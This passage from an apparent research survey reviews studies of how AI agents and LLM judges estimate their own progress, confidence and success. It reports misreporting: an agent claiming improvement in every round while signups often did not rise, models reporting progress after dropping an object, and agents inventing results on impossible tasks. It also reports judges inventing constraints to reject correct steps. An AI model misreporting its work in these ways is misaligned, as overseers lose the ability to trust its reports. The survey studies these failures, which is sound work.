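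Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal largely to changes of direction. Confidence in an approach the agent is about to abandon is a poor guide to whether the final answer will be correct. On BrowseComp, a set of web research questions, the agent dropped one line of search for another at least once in 87% of runs. In one successful run, confidence sank from 70% to 55% over four searches before the agent found the right page. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change of direction and reached 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. This only partly supports the explanation, because the later steps were also closer to the end of the run. An agent also can't use the pattern directly, because it can't know during a run which change of direction will be the last.

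On Terminal-Bench, where commands leave lasting changes and agents switch direction less, halfway confidence was more informative. Three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Both ranges are higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues asked the working agent, which had run commands and seen the results, while the estimating agents in the earlier study could only read. The models and tasks also differed, and both studies mostly compared runs of different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may account for part of each figure.

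Because AUROC jumps late, warnings are more reliable at the end of a run than halfway through. Suppose an operator flags every run with confidence below 80%. Of the runs flagged at the halfway point, 68% fail, barely above the overall failure rate of 62%. At the end, 95% of flagged runs are failures, and the flags catch 46% of all failures. Li and colleagues compared an agent that paused to rethink whenever its confidence dropped with one that finished its run and started over if its final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, starting over gave higher accuracy with both models tested and on all three question sets. Starting over suits research because, unlike in shopping, a finished run changes nothing.

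*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) collected progress reports and outcome forecasts from the same runs. Eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, carried out 100 household tasks in a simulator that sometimes made an action fail or an object drop from the agent's hand. At every step the model listed the requirements it had met so far and those it expected to meet by the end, and stated its confidence in each list.

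Early in a run, models judged their progress fairly well, because the correct answer was usually that they had met no requirements yet. Late in a run, they overestimated it by 11 to 22 percentage points. Their outcome forecasts, by contrast, became more accurate during the run. These forecasts started close to complete success and fell toward the truth as fewer steps remained, though they were still too high at the end. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that self-assessment is most reliable at the end.

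Models' errors about their progress also affect their forecasts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash picked up a mop and correctly reported progress. When the simulator then made it drop the mop, it reported no change, and its confidence stayed at 99%. After falsely reporting progress, models generally became more confident in their forecasts, though their confidence rose less than after real progress.

Confidence in the outcome forecasts had a pooled AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81, and 0.70 to 0.87 when Yang and colleagues compared only reports from the same run. This confidence is the model's probability that its forecast is correct, so a model that rightly predicts failure should also be confident. The figures therefore measure something different from the mid-run results of Kaddour and colleagues, which look far worse. The same-run figure compares earlier and later forecasts within one attempt, so it can't show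 whether a failing run gets a lower score than a successful one. The pooled figure covers tasks of very different difficulty, from waving a hand to errands with several goals. Rescaling the confidence to fit past results again worked well, cutting the calibration error of the outcome forecasts from 9–45% to 4–8%.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, September 2026) measures how accurately agents report the stage a task has reached. It uses τ²-bench, in which agents help simulated telecom and retail customers. Agents had to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or finished. Wang and colleagues derived the correct tag from the simulated system itself. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90% of the time before acting and 87% to 89% after finishing, but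 only 6% to 12% when they had changed something but not finished.

Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, had the opposite weakness. They were right 74% to 100% of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48% to 64% of the time once it was complete. Whenever they were wrong about a completed task, they named an earlier stage. Some of this caution seems reasonable, because many of the errors came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was gone, or in tasks that ended by handing the customer to a human, which the agent may not have regarded as finished.

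When the older models chose the wrong tag mid-task, they also mostly chose one for too early a stage, whereas the models in Yang and colleagues' study overstated their progress. The tag definitions probably explain part of this. The worst runs were concentrated in tasks with several faults. An agent that has fixed one fault and is asking about the next is still gathering information in the ordinary sense, but the correct tag is "something changed but not finished". Such an agent could correctly identify every remaining fault and still choose the wrong tag. One GPT-5.5 run succeeded even though both of its mid-task tags were wrong.

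### Whether judging oneself is the problem

If models are too generous to their own work, a judge from another company might solve the problem. Kaddour and colleagues tested this with 25 tasks, having GPT and Gemini estimate the success of both their own and each other's patches:

| Judge | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.72 |

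GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT did succeed more often on the full set of tasks. Kaddour and colleagues describe the ratings as self-preference in GPT and its opposite in Gemini, but a simpler explanation is that both judges preferred GPT's patches by about 20 points, which leaves only about two points of self-preference. The sample is small, but overconfidence appeared in all four combinations of judge and patch author, so self-preference can't be its main cause.

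Larger studies do find that models tend to miss their own errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They measured how much a judge would help if a model kept answering until the judge accepted:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

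If 50% of a model's answers are right, and 60% of those a judge accepts are right, the gain from using the judge is 10 points. Gains were smallest when a model judged itself and largest when the judge came from another model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Stronger models gained little from judging themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

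Much of this seems to happen because a model makes the same mistake when judging as when answering. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had answered. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5 after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier answer, they repeated essentially the same error in 79% of cases. A model that misreads a scan the same way twice will approve its first answer even if it has no bias towards its own work.

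Models can also be biased by who appears to have written the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated code patches higher when the conversation presented the patches as their own earlier output than when it named no author. The effect occurred mainly for patches the model had actually written. Scoring the work in a fresh context removes this cue, but not the mistakes the model makes both when writing and when judging.

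Other apparent cases of self-preference are preferences for a style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini also chose Claude's code 63% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 64% of the time. Claude's code contained more documentation, and Claude also favoured code with more documentation when it judged two other models.

A judge can be stricter with other models' work without being any better at judging it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code from all ten, with each wrong program paired with a correct one. The three GPT models among them were much more lenient with their own code:

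| Code under review | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own | 66–86% | 68–82% |
| Other models' | 39–55% | 37–52% |

These reviewers accepted wrong programs about as often as correct ones, whoever had written them. Giving the review to another model would catch more faulty code, but it would also reject far more good code. The bug-finding prompt produced the same uniform shift in GPT-5.2-Codex. The reviewers' own tests ran successfully in nearly all of these reviews, so being able to run code isn't enough if the tests miss the fault.

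The strength of the judge also matters. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check advanced mathematics. Gemini had more trouble finding errors in its own answers than in the other models' answers, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judge of the three, couldn't find the errors in the stronger models' work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts raised it to 84.5%, over two thirds of that gain. No reviewer improved Claude's drafts.

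New evidence can help either kind of judge. *VeriHarness* (2026) notes that a model checking its own work can compare several attempts and look up the facts on which they differ. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, found that larger code reviewers were not consistently better. When reviewers had decisive test results, five of six improved at both catching faulty patches and accepting good ones, and two classified all 122 runs correctly. However, the test results came from the benchmark's official tests, which an operator wouldn't have.

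### Agents that grade their own work

Most agents already check their work before they stop. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the first complete solution in runs by ten agents on Terminal-Bench, then rebuilt the environment at that point and ran the official test. The agents had gone on to check their solution in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but the checks missed 39% of the wrong solutions.

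As a result, only 52% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were correct. This is partly because the reported rates imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right. A pass therefore raised the probability of success from roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which is useful evidence but not enough to justify stopping. Continuing to work after the first solution raised accuracy by 25 points on average, even though the agents repaired only half of the errors they found.

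Repeated self-review doesn't necessarily correct errors that the first review missed. Jin and colleagues fed each model's verdict on its medical answer back to it for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and approved by the model at the end, while only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied an agent that kept editing a website to win more signups. Simulated visitors decided whether to sign up by a fixed formula that the agent couldn't see, based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The agent made six changes per run, and after each one a gate decided whether to keep it. Park and Choi ran each kind of gate three times, starting from about 33 signups:

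| What the gate relied on | Kept when signups did not rise | Kept when signups rose | Best result | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's reading of the files | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. In one run that relied on its claims, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The next three added testimonials and other standard marketing devices, and signups fell to 91.

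The gate that used measured signups had a perfect record because it couldn't make a mistake by this standard. The stronger model erred in both directions, which is more informative. Its reasons were often sensible, but it couldn't tell from the files how these visitors would respond. In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, and the same judge made no errors. The agent's own claims were still worthless there, and half of the changes it approved achieved nothing. These are small pilot experiments with artificial visitors, and signups were a flawed target. For example, removing email verification raised signups, but the judge had rejected that change because it would let in unverified accounts.

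A rule that relies on the agent's report can also fail because the agent never gives one. In a scripted test with eight models, Wang and colleagues compared a system that required a stage report in order to stop with one that stopped when the agent made no further tool calls. The system that required a report had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower. Only 1.6% of its runs ended because of a premature claim of completion, while 22.7% ended because of a missing report.

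An agent may carry on even when it recognizes that a task can't be completed. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5.5 agent 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it stopped and gave the right reason without inventing a result in only 26. Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the instructions and control program around the model. Correct responses rose from 45% to 94% on the tasks used in the search. They also applied the method to retail tasks and tested the resulting agent on new ones. Correct responses to impossible requests stayed at 25%, while success on feasible requests fell from 59% to 28%. A version of the search that also rewarded completing feasible tasks avoided that loss.

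## Judgements of steps and progress compared with human labels

Recognizing that part of a task is impossible is also hard for a judge that reads the run from outside. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on this question and three others, using 67,264 human labels on 305 desktop tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals. The average run took 55 steps, and the average task had nine subgoals, such as creating a spreadsheet, adding totals and inserting a chart. Each subgoal depended on the ones before it.

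### Completion, progress and feasibility

For every step of a recorded run, an annotator noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step moved it forward, and whether the step completed it. A reviewer labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's answers. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the whole finished run in one call, including every screenshot.

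The scores below are macro-F1. The F1 score for one answer, such as "infeasible", combines how often the judge is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rare answer counts as much as the common one.

| Question about the step | Human reviewer | Judge without reasoning | Judge with maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
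| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| Does the step advance it? | 94.1 | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete it? | 97.6 | 67.8 | 94.3 |

With maximum reasoning, the judge was almost as good as a person at recognizing completed subgoals. The figure of 94.3 somewhat overstates its ability, because Wang and colleagues scored completion only at steps where the judge had already answered the other questions correctly. But on a simpler test without this filter, the judge was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for the human reviewer. Its estimate of the share of subgoals completed was off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for the reviewer. Current models can therefore measure progress in a finished run quite accurately.

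Estimating value depends more on the other two labels. Completed subgoals measure progress, but a run can meet nearly every requirement and still have a value of zero, like the kettle order for an island the shop doesn't serve. A judge that misses infeasible subgoals will score such a run too high. Such mistakes also waste steps, since agents in OSWorld-Pro took an average of 18.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal they attempted, compared with 6.2 on each subgoal they completed.

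A search needs a judgement of whether each step advances its subgoal, because most of the actions it compares don't complete one. In OSWorld-Pro, only 10.6% of steps completed a subgoal, while 59.8% advanced one. If none of the kettle agent's five possible clicks completes a subgoal, all five get the same completion label, and only a judgement of which clicks help can distinguish them.

Even perfect answers to these questions wouldn't give the value, because the annotators called a subgoal feasible if an agent taking appropriate actions could still complete it, even if the agent in question couldn't.

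More reasoning raised most of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores but lowered its feasibility score. The model answered "infeasible" at 9.7% of steps without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning, while human labels marked 15.3% of steps as infeasible. Perhaps longer reasoning turns up more ways the agent might still succeed. The feasibility score of GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model, fell less, from 65.2 to 62.0. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest, scored 58.9 both without reasoning and with maximum reasoning. All three models did better than a judge that always answered "feasible", which would score about 46.

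Wang and colleagues point out that the labels for feasibility and step progress are less certain. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, as 0.847 for feasibility and 0.869 for progress, compared with 0.940 for completion and 0.987 for the choice of subgoal. Feasibility can be hard to judge because a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. Progress can be ambiguous too. If an edit adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say that it advances the subgoal or that it doesn't.

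This ambiguity explains only part of the gap, because the human reviewers faced it too and still scored 91.6 and 94.1. But they also had several pages of rules, under which, for example, checking work that is already done usually doesn't count as progress. The judge's prompt, as Wang and colleagues print it, requires a "yes" or "no" on each question but doesn't define the terms. Adding the rules to the prompt might close some of the gap.

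### Correct steps in failed runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) contains 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks. The tasks came from four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia), GAIA (research with web tools), BFCL (sequences of function calls) and τ²-Bench (customer service). People labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, where neutral covers reasonable exploration that achieves little. After a mistake, later steps that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated.

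The judge reads the complete run, including the result of every action. It is prompted to use only what the agent knew at each step, but nothing prevents it from using later results.

The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. A judge that called every step correct would score roughly 63%. Two human annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have made them agree more often. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84% of steps, only slightly more than the best judge's 81.6%.

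Finding the first mistake was harder. Gemini identified the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, in 65.8% of runs. This measures agreement with people about where the agent went wrong, not whether that step lowered its chance of success. In Shen and colleagues' study, most of the steps that judges labelled as the first mistake did not lower it.

The human labels show why even accurate step judgements are a poor substitute for value:

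| Benchmark | Steps in successful runs | Correct | Steps in failed runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.7 | 82% | 5.2 | 26% |
| GAIA | 4.0 | 81% | 7.8 | 27% |
| BFCL | 11.5 | 92% | 9.6 | 64% |
| τ²-Bench | 12.6 | 89% | 15.8 | 47% |

In failed BFCL runs, nearly two thirds of the steps were correct. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five agents, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make many mistakes.

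Adding step labels to a verdict on the final result helped judges choose between runs. Fan and colleagues had five judges choose among eight runs for each GAIA question. Each judge first set aside the runs it judged to have failed, then used its step labels to choose among the rest. All five did better this way than by taking the first run they judged successful. The best judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, improved from 56.6% to 64.2%. These percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the gain is about four questions.

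### Judging an action before its result

A value function has to score an action without knowing how the run will end. *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) introduced the Action Judge benchmark, which comes closer to this situation. It contains 3,000 decisions by agents doing web research, working in a terminal or writing software. The judge sees the task, the available tools, the history, and the agent's proposed action with its reasoning, but not the action's result or anything that follows.

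The judge must classify the action as critical, exploratory or noisy. A critical action closes an important gap, an exploratory one reduces uncertainty, and a noisy one contributes little or leads in the wrong direction.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained for the purpose | 72.5% | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.8% | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.9% | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.8% | 45.1 |

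Gemini 3 Pro was only slightly more accurate than a judge that always answers "noisy", which would be right 45.5% of the time.

These labels come from models, not people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled each action three times while seeing the rest of the run, and Sun and colleagues kept only the actions that received the same label every time. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had labelled all of these actions consistently when it could see what happened next, but it matched its own labels only 60.8% of the time when it couldn't. The two prompts differed in other ways, but the drop suggests that much of the evidence about an action's usefulness appears only in its result.

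No judge could score 100% on such a test. If a search query has an even chance of returning the crucial page, its label depends on luck, and even the best forecast will be wrong half the time. Sun and colleagues note that each label describes one observed continuation of an action rather than its value across all possible futures. They also took the decisions only from runs that succeeded or scored above 0.8, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can recognize a hopeless run.

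The trained model's 10.6-point lead also calls for caution, because it learned from 60,000 examples that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had labelled in much the same way and may partly have learned that model's labelling habits.

### Approving failed runs

Judges often approve work that has failed. Andrade, Cha and colleagues named this tendency agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (July 2025). They asked judges to label about 1,300 finished runs from web and desktop tasks as a success, a partial success or a failure, and counted partial successes as failures. They took the correct answers from the benchmarks' automatic checks, after repairing the web checks. On a separate set of runs, the repaired checks matched human labels in 98% of cases.

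In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge marked the run as correct and gave reasons.

GPT-4.1 Mini recognized only 40% of failed runs, while GPT-5 recognized 78%. Since the agents used other models, self-preference can't be the main cause of the missed failures. A majority vote over eight replies hardly helped. It raised the share of failures that Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized from 47% to 48% on web tasks and lowered it from 63% to 62% on desktop tasks. Like averaging, voting can't remove an error that most of the replies share. The rating scale mattered more, as the judge recognized only 36% of failures on web tasks without "partial success" as an option.

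Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy called self-grounded verification, which has two steps. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task. It then receives the run and its own description, and gives a verdict. For the kettle task, the description might include checking the capacity, price and delivery date, and placing the order. The model can then notice that the agent never checked the delivery date.

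| Judge | Failed runs recognized, before | After | Successful runs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 54% | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most, by 25 points in failure detection and 14 in overall accuracy. Across the 14 model settings tested, the median gains were 14 points in failure detection and between 7 and 8 in overall accuracy.

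The remedy makes judges stricter, mainly with failed runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's approval rate fell by 21 percentage points for failed runs but only 6 points for successful ones. By contrast, the bug-finding prompt from the previous section lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's scores equally for good and bad patches. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of failures recognized and the share of successes accepted, so Gemini's rose from 0.75 to 0.82. However, this AUROC mostly compares runs of different tasks, so it doesn't show how well the judge would choose between two runs of the same task.

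Over-approval also depends on what the prompt asks. When asked to find the earliest mistake in a run, the GPT-6 judges in Shen and colleagues' study marked one in most of the successful runs. Andrade and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest had the smallest bias, so current models may well be less lenient.

### Longer runs and higher scores

A judge that approves too many steps will tend to favour long runs if the final score counts its approvals. In Fan and colleagues' data, failed runs were longer than successful ones on every benchmark except BFCL. If a judge approved every step, the average failed GAIA run would get 7.8 approvals and the average successful one 4.0.

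Fan and colleagues chose among eight GAIA runs in two ways, by the number of approved steps and by the share of steps approved. Choosing by share raised accuracy for all five judges, by 4 to 8 percentage points, or two to four questions. However, it can reward an agent that stops after one good step. The comparison also tests only the rule for combining labels, so it doesn't prove that the judges themselves prefer longer runs.

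The best evidence that judges favour longer unfinished runs is Kwok and colleagues' finding that a judge's scores tended to rise with the step number even when the run later failed. A bonus for length raises the scores of sibling states equally, because they are at the same depth in the tree. But best-first search also compares states at different depths, so a judge that favours long runs will keep the search on one path when it should go back and try another.

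Long runs are also harder to judge. Fan and colleagues found that judges were 4 to 13 points less accurate at labelling steps on the longest quarter of runs in each benchmark, and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first mistake. Gemini 3 Flash lost much less accuracy with reasoning than without it.

### The order of runs and criteria

*ArenaRL* judges each pair of runs in both orders, which corrects a constant preference for the run read first. If the judge adds 0.05 to the score of the run it reads first, it will always prefer that run when two siblings differ in value by only 0.01. If the true difference between the runs is d and the bonus for coming first is β, the measured difference is d + β in one order and d − β in the other, so averaging the two gives d.

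The same method works for larger groups. With five siblings, moving the first one to the end after each reading puts every sibling in every position once over five readings. This cancels the effect of position if each position's bonus is the same for every run. If the judge favours the first run only when it is unsure, some bias will remain.

Andrade and colleagues tested 28 versions of the judge's prompt, some of which shuffled or reversed the criteria. The verdicts stayed clustered at the favourable end of the scale, so the order of the criteria doesn't cause the over-approval. The judges also rarely chose "uncertain" when it was an option.

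The order in which the judge receives information mattered more. The judge performed worse when a single prompt showed it the run and asked for both a description of a typical solution and a verdict than when these were two separate steps. Andrade and colleagues explain that, with the single prompt, the model tends to fit its description to the run. For example, if the kettle agent skips the delivery date, the judge may leave delivery out of its description of how people buy a kettle.

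### Missed faulty tool calls

Fan and colleagues list faulty tool calls among the errors that judges commonly miss. An agent may choose the wrong tool, give it badly formed input, or use it in a way that works but doesn't serve the task. The paper doesn't report how often judges miss such calls, but the results on BFCL, which consists of tool calls, give an indication. A judge that called every step correct would score about 77% on BFCL, and only three of the 20 judges did better. The other 17 must have rejected many sound steps as well as missing faulty ones. Fan and colleagues also describe judges that invent constraints and mark correct steps as violating them.

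A faulty action on a screen can be a click on the wrong button. Andrade and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to count the red keys in a picture and post a comment. With the two-step method, the judge detected that the agent had stopped before submitting a required comment, but missed that the agent had miscounted the keys and posted in the wrong place. Detecting the misplaced post would have required identifying which small button the agent had clicked.

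Marking the clickable items on each screenshot with numbered boxes made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 47% of failures on web tasks with the boxes and 44% without them. On desktop tasks, it recognized 63% with them and 64% without. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in finding the first mistake on BFCL from 40.8% to 64.0%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 52.8% to 44.4%.

Training on human labels looks more promising. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their runs, and the share of steps it labelled correctly in the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The collection has five runs of each task, so some test tasks may also have appeared in training.

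### Remedies on unfinished runs

All of these remedies were tested on judging finished runs. For unfinished runs, the evidence is whether the agent succeeds more often, which doesn't directly measure the judge's accuracy.

Andrade and colleagues had a judge check a desktop agent every five steps and give it feedback. The agent's success rate on OSWorld was 22% without a judge, 24% with an ordinary judge and 27% with one that used the two-step method. The rate was 25% when the two-step judge waited until the agent tried to stop before intervening. Earlier checks seemed to help a little, perhaps because this agent often got into situations it couldn't recover from.

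They also tested a robot in simulation, where a judge could order a new plan every 20 time steps. The robot succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts (24%) without a judge, 8 of 50 (16%) with an ordinary judge and 16 of 50 (32%) with a two-step judge. These are too few attempts to be sure of the ranking.

The gain was larger on web tasks, where the judge intervened when the agent tried to stop. Success rose from 45% to 46% with an ordinary judge and to 54% with the two-step method. The stricter judge wrongly rejected a successful run on 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. An agent that receives mistaken feedback can check its work again and keep the result. False alarms did far more damage in Shen and colleagues' calculation, where each one discarded a run that would have succeeded.

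Sun and colleagues tested their trained judge before each action. When it called the proposed action noisy, the same model wrote a replacement for both the action and the reasoning behind it. To separate the benefit of good judgement from that of the rewriting, they also replaced actions at random, at the same rate. The agent was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B throughout:

| When the system replaced an action | BrowseComp | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Doc2Repo |
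|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| At random | 44.1 | 40.8 | 43.9 |
| When the trained judge objected | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| When the agent's own model objected, with its own replacement | 39.3 | 30.7 | 44.4 |

Choosing actions with the trained judge scored 4 to 7.5 points higher than choosing them at random, which is good evidence that its judgements are useful during a run. Without that training, the same underlying model made the agent worse on two of the three benchmarks when it judged and rewrote its own actions.

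## Predictors trained on outcomes, and acting on their warnings

Sun and colleagues trained their action judge on another model's labels. The outcome of a finished run is a more direct source, and it can serve as the label for every partial run that led to it. For example, the state after the kettle agent's fifth click counts as a success if the agent ends up ordering the right kettle, and as a failure if it orders the wrong one.

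A single label of this kind is crude, because chance plays a part in every outcome. Training on many runs averages this out. If a partial run's true value is V and the model predicts v, the expected squared error is:

E[(v − outcome)²] = (v − V)² + V(1 − V)

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the error is smallest when v equals V. With enough examples, the model learns the probability of success for the agent and step budget that produced the runs. Prompts for judges often leave out the agent and step budget.

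### A value head trained on final answers

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, used this approach on Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. They added a value head, a small network that turns the model's internal representation of a partial solution into one number. They then sampled solutions to training problems, checked the final answers, and minimized:

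L = E[ Σ (v(h_t) − z_t)² ]

The sum is over the steps of a solution. The target at step t, z_t, is either the final result or a blend of that result and the network's later estimates.

The training sets held 7,500 school mathematics problems and about 1,000 Game of 24 puzzles. Feng and colleagues then ran the same search with three sources of scores, with a fine-tuned Llama 2 proposing the steps:

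| Source of the scores | School mathematics | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2, trained on outcomes | 52.5% | 64.8% |

The trained scorer beat a prompted model that was much stronger in general. Its lead shrank to 1.3 points in mathematics and 3.6 in the Game of 24 when GPT-3.5 proposed the steps. One likely reason is that the scorer had learned from Llama 2's solutions and so estimated Llama 2's chances of success.

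Search also used more computation than a single answer, about 485 tokens per mathematics problem instead of 98. When Feng and colleagues spent 500 tokens on several independent answers and used a trained scorer to weight the vote among them, accuracy was 52.3%, practically the same as with search. In the Game of 24, search was still more accurate, reaching 64.8% with 369 tokens, while the weighted vote reached 50.6% with 684. These results are from 2023, and prompted judges have improved greatly since then.

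### Learning from one step of lookahead

Outcomes can be expensive to collect, and on a real shopping site they may require placing orders. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, trained a value model without them. From a given page s, the agent tries several actions, and the current value model V_k scores the page s′ that each one leads to. The best of these scores becomes the new target for the original page:

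y(s) = γ × max V_k(s′)

The maximum is over the actions tried, and γ is a discount factor that can make later success count for less. Suppose the value model scores the kettle results page at 0.35, and five different clicks on that page lead to pages scored 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. With γ at 1, the new target for the results page is 0.60. The next model, V_{k+1}, learns to give that score without trying the clicks. It also learns to write the best action, the page that would follow, and the reason for that page's score.

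Mendes and Ritter collected nearly 1,500 examples from 50 tasks in WebShop, a simulated shop, and used them to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as a value model. They tested it on 500 other tasks, with an agent that always took the highest-scoring action and had three attempts at each task. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the agent, training the value model raised success from 26.4% to 36.6%, compared with 40.6% when a prompted GPT-4o scored the actions. With GPT-4o as the agent, success was 40.6% with the trained value model and 40.8% with the prompted GPT-4o. They estimate that their method cost a tenth as much as using GPT-4o for the scores, and a thirty-seventh as much as an earlier system based on Monte Carlo tree search.

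Most of the gain came from the written reasons. In a test that removed parts of the training data, success was 30% without training, 34% after training on the numbers alone, and 42% after training on the full text.

Because this method never uses outcomes, it can pass on the value model's mistakes. If the model overrates a bundle offer that can't arrive by Friday, the page that links to the offer will also get a target that is too high. Taking the maximum adds the selection effect, which can push the target above the true value even when the scores are unbiased. Further rounds of training didn't improve results on WebShop, and Mendes and Ritter attribute this to the difficulty of simulating more than one step ahead.

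### Probes on the agent's activations

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, known as activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds them up, and converts the total to a probability:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, and training on outcomes sets the weights w and the constant b. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) fitted such probes to the activations at the last token of an agent's action, with a separate probe for each of the first six rounds. It tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on WebShop and on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items. Each combination of model and environment had 800 runs.

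The highest AUROC after one round was 0.86, for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, AUROC rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks left out of its training data, so it couldn't have memorized which tasks fail. But each figure pools different tasks, so a probe may still have scored well partly by picking up on how hard a new task was.

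To save computation, the system ends a run as soon as any of the six probes gives a score above its threshold, so a run that would have succeeded must pass every check to finish. If two checks each pass 98% of such runs, together they may pass anywhere from 96% to 98%, depending on how many of the same runs they stop. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the six thresholds jointly, with a target for the share of otherwise successful runs that pass every check. The system saved 25% to 60% of the agent's tokens with a target of 90%, and 14% to 45% with a target of 95%.

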